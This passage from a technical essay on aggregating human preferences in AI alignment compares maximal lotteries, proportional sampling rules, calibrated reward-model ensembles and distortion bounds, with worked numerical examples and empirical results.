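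Maura-Rivero and colleagues also stress a theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt (2020) that maximal lotteries are the only way to satisfy versions of Arrow's axioms for lotteries while treating voters alike. The theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility by restricting how people compare lotteries and allowing the group's preferences to be intransitive. Under its version of independence, the group's preference between two lotteries depends only on how people feel about the responses in them. Adding a response can still change the other responses' probabilities. In the 20-person example, a gets 100% if a and b are the only options, and 57% once c is added. The colour experiment met the stricter condition, that adding a response leaves the other probabilities unchanged, only because blue is a Condorcet winner.

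Under the lottery, extra support can hurt a response. Suppose one of the three people who rank the responses c, b, a moves a above b. The margin of a over b rises from 4 to 6, and the lottery becomes 1/2 for a, 1/8 for b and 3/8 for c. The probability of a falls from 57% to 50% even though a gained a supporter against b. This violates monotonicity, which BT training satisfies when each response has its own score. The person could also benefit by misreporting their ranking in this way, because their favourite, c, rises from 29% to 38% and both responses they like less become rarer.

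Groups can gain far more by misreporting their preferences. In an example from Kim and colleagues, three groups of nearly equal size each have a different favourite response. Suppose their shares are 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3%, and each group splits evenly over the other two responses. The first group's favourite is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If everyone in the third group claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first group's, the majorities form a cycle, and the probability of the third group's favourite rises from 0% to 94%.

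When people split 60 to 40 between two responses, the maximal lottery always gives the majority's response. It stops other responses from arbitrarily influencing the outcome, but the 40% never get the response they prefer.

### Shares in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues propose two axioms that ask for proportion instead of victory. Let w_k be the share of people who rank response y_k first. Population-proportional alignment requires

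π(y_k) ≥ α · w_k for every response y_k,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the profile. At α = 1, every group's favourite appears exactly as often as the group's share of the population. Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by lying. After any misreport by the people who rank y_k first, the policy must satisfy

π(y_k) ≤ γ₁w_k + γ₂, with γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

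A group can then get its favourite all the time only if it is the whole population.

Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms perfectly, but it requires everyone's first choice, which anonymous comparisons do not reveal. The comparisons do put an upper limit on w_k, the share of people who rank y_k first. Those people also prefer y_k to each rival, so w_k cannot exceed u_k, y_k's lowest share of support against any rival. Kim and colleagues' rule makes each response's probability proportional to u_k. With a 60 to 40 split over two responses, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the policy gives the responses with exactly those probabilities.

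An earlier section described two groups of five people with identical comparisons, in which a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each by 3 to 2. Three people rank a first in one group, but only one does in the other. The limits are 0.6 for a and 0.4 each for b and c, so the rule outputs a 43% of the time and b and c 29% each. In both groups, each answer's probability is at least 71% of the share of people who rank it first.

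The rule also resists lying much better than the lottery does. In the example with three nearly equal groups, the third group's misreport raises its favourite's probability from 33% to 37%. Kim and colleagues prove that no group with share w can lie to raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2.

Proportionality is incompatible with Condorcet consistency, which gives a Condorcet winner all the probability and leaves none for other people's favourites. Kim and colleagues compromise by multiplying each u_k by exp(c · u_k) before rescaling. With a 60 to 40 split, the majority's response gets 65% at c = 1 and 92% at c = 10. The rule becomes Condorcet-consistent as c grows without limit.

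They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choices beat a randomly drawn film in 77.8% of comparisons and NLHF's in 77.1%, but both had an α of zero because some people's favourites were never chosen. The proportional rule reached an α of 0.49 and won 59.9% of comparisons. When a group lied about its preferences, its favourite's probability rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under the compromise at c = 1.

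The results for language models are weaker, and no human judged any of the answers. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and simulated preferences over ten colours, the rule raised α from zero under direct preference optimization (DPO) to 0.09 but lowered the win rate against the original model from 86% to 62%. On general instructions, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers, α rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for differences in style but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for differences in expertise.

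The first axiom is weak because α may depend on the profile and can be arbitrarily small, so the axiom requires only that every favourite have nonzero probability. Ordinary RLHF with finite rewards and a penalty for diverging from the base model meets that condition if the base model can produce every response. A fixed α would make the axiom stronger, but Kim and colleagues prove that no rule based on comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/m with m responses.

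The axiom also counts only first choices, so near-copies distort it as they distort the majority criterion. Suppose 60% of people want a formal answer and 40% want a casual one. The list contains one casual answer and ten formal ones that tie with one another. Each formal answer has a limit of 0.5 and the casual one has a limit of 0.4, so the casual answer gets 7% of the probability instead of 40%. To use the rule on text, a developer would first have to group responses by what they have in common.

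### Ensembles that reproduce disagreement

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid first choices altogether. They train several reward models, give each a weight, and train a separate policy on each one. Let p*(x, y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z on prompt x, and p̂(x, y, z) the total weight of the reward models that score y above z. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

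E[(p̂(x, y, z) − p*(x, y, z))²] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the base model. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, two opposed reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have no error. Equal weights give an error of 0.01. A single reward model has to side with somebody, and siding with the majority gives an error of 0.16.

A small ensemble can be enough. If the developer could copy the true rewards of n randomly chosen people, the expected error on any pair would be at most 1/(4n), so 25 people would bring it down to 0.01 for any number of prompts. Halpern and colleagues prove that, in general, on the order of 1/ε reward models suffice to keep the error to ε. But finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with all the shares known, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

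They therefore build the ensemble one model at a time. The first reward model learns to match the annotators' vote shares, each later one learns from the remaining errors, and they readjust the weights after adding each model. On held-out prompts from four datasets, ensembles of two to four models, built from Llama 3 8B, had lower error than any single ordering of the responses could achieve. The gains faded after about six models.

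That baseline is easy to beat because it uses a single reward only to rank the options, so every predicted preference has probability 0 or 1. In the five-voter colour example, the best single ordering has an average squared error of 0.107, while the probabilities from an ordinary BT fit have an error of 0.031. An ensemble of two rewards, one for each ranking, has zero error. Comparing the ensemble with BT probabilities would show how much the extra models add.

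Calibration also leaves the policy open. The two groups of five people with identical comparisons are themselves two perfectly calibrated ensembles for the same data. If a developer strongly optimises one policy for each person's reward and answers with one of the five at random, the results differ widely:

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 43% | 29% | 29% |
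| Ensemble copied from the first group | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Ensemble copied from the second group | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit of pairwise data and suggest asking annotators for rankings or for the best of several responses.

### When a minority view should not be sampled

Proportional answers are wrong for some questions, because nobody benefits when false or harmful answers appear in proportion to their support. If 5% of annotators believe that a dangerous mixture of medicines is safe, a proportional policy gives that advice 50,000 times in a million. If some annotators like answers that help someone harm a third person, the policy gives those answers in proportion too.

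Halpern and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues, and that they do not want the model to mirror the population there. They add that frequent refusals make a model less useful and that apparently neutral answers can hide a slant.

Another reply is that the developer can use an ensemble without choosing a policy at random. The developer can show the user several policies' answers side by side, combine them into one statement, or pick the policy that fits what the user has asked for. Someone who asks about a disputed tax reform is better served by hearing both sides' arguments than by hearing one side chosen at random. Random sampling suits stories, images and recommendations, where variety is valuable in itself.

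Halpern and colleagues also prove that an ensemble can drop its most extreme members without losing much calibration. This offers little protection, because a reward model counts as extreme only if it disagrees with people more than twice as often as the best single reward would. On MultiPref, one of their datasets, an average of 63% of annotators chose the majority's response, so even the best reward disagrees with about 37% of choices. A model could disagree with people about 74% of the time and still not count as extreme. Dropping extreme models could also remove views that are unpopular but not dangerous.

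Proportionality is a reasonable axiom only among responses that are already acceptable on other grounds. Many kinds of jokes, tones and explanation lengths are acceptable, so a minority has a fair claim to a share of the responses. When the question is whether a medicine is safe, the only acceptable responses are different wordings of the correct answer. The axiom doesn't specify which responses are acceptable, so a developer has to decide that before counting anyone's preferences.

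### Distortion as an alternative to axioms

One can also judge a policy by its distortion, the worst-case loss of welfare mentioned earlier. Give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and let W(π) be the average utility that people get from policy π. A method's distortion is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

(highest average utility any policy could achieve) / W(π),

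where π is the policy the method learns from unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that in the worst case people get a fifth of what they could have had.

Dai and Fleisig had called for research on distortion in alignment, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) gave the first systematic results in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where u is that person's utility. The number η, which they write as β, measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time at η = 1 and 99.3% of the time at η = 5. A high η makes choices more consistent but hides how strongly people feel, because they pick the response they prefer almost every time, whether the preference is slight or strong.

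The earlier example of a mild majority preference that hides a strong minority one shows the loss in average utility. On the present scale, with η = 10, suppose 90% of people value response a at 0.0225 and b at 0, while 10% value a at 0 and b at 1. Response a wins 50.04% of comparisons, so a maximal lottery and a policy that fully optimises the BT reward both always choose it. The average utility is then 0.020, whereas b would give 0.1, nearly five times as much.

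No rule can reliably avoid this loss. If the first group's utility were very slightly lower, the comparison would be an exact tie. If we also added 98 responses that everyone values exactly as they value a, all comparisons among the 100 responses would split evenly, and the data wouldn't show which one is b. Any rule must give at least one response no more than 1% of the probability. That response could be b, and people would then get about a fifth of the possible welfare. Comparisons fail to identify welfare because they average a curved function of people's utility differences.

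Maximal lotteries reach the best distortion that any rule can guarantee when each person judges one pair. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short proof, based on an inequality from Gölz and colleagues. If a person values y at u and z at v, then

2σ(η(u − v)) − 1 ≤ (η/2)u − (2σ(η) − 1)v.

The left side is the person's expected contribution to the margin of y over z. Now draw y from the maximal lottery p and z from the best possible policy q, and average over people. The left side is at least zero, because nothing beats a maximal lottery on average. It follows that

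W(q)/W(p) ≤ (η/2)/(2σ(η) − 1).

This limit is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 5 and 5.0 at η = 10. For large η it is (1/2 + o(1))η, where o(1) shrinks to zero as η grows.

Gölz and colleagues prove that BT reward learning, without the penalty for leaving the base model, has a distortion of at least (1 − o(1))η and at most on the order of η². For large η, its worst case is therefore at least about twice as bad as the lottery's. If the policy must stay within a fixed divergence of the base model, NLHF keeps its guarantee, measured against the best policy within the same limit, but the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in η. That distortion can even be infinite for a fixed η if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently.

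These bounds give developers a single number for comparing methods that each violate some axiom, which the axioms themselves don't provide. But the number depends on value judgements too, because the bounds assume that everyone's utilities run between the same limits and that everyone chooses with the same reliability. Like the approximation ratios discussed earlier, it also depends on where the zero point lies. In the example above, a distortion of nearly 5 corresponds to an average loss of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average can also hide a badly served minority as easily as a majority vote can. If 60% of people value a at 1 and b at 0, and the other 40% the reverse, always answering a achieves an average of 0.6, the highest any single policy can, and so has a distortion of 1.

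Brodkey and colleagues address this last problem by letting the policy depend on the user. Their method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, and learns one policy that meets the same distortion limit within every group. If users' groups can be used to tell which response they prefer, everyone in the 60 to 40 example gets a utility of 1. The guarantee approaches perfection for groups whose members share a favourite. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The developer has to choose the groups in advance and know each user's membership, and the method needs more data as the smallest group shrinks.
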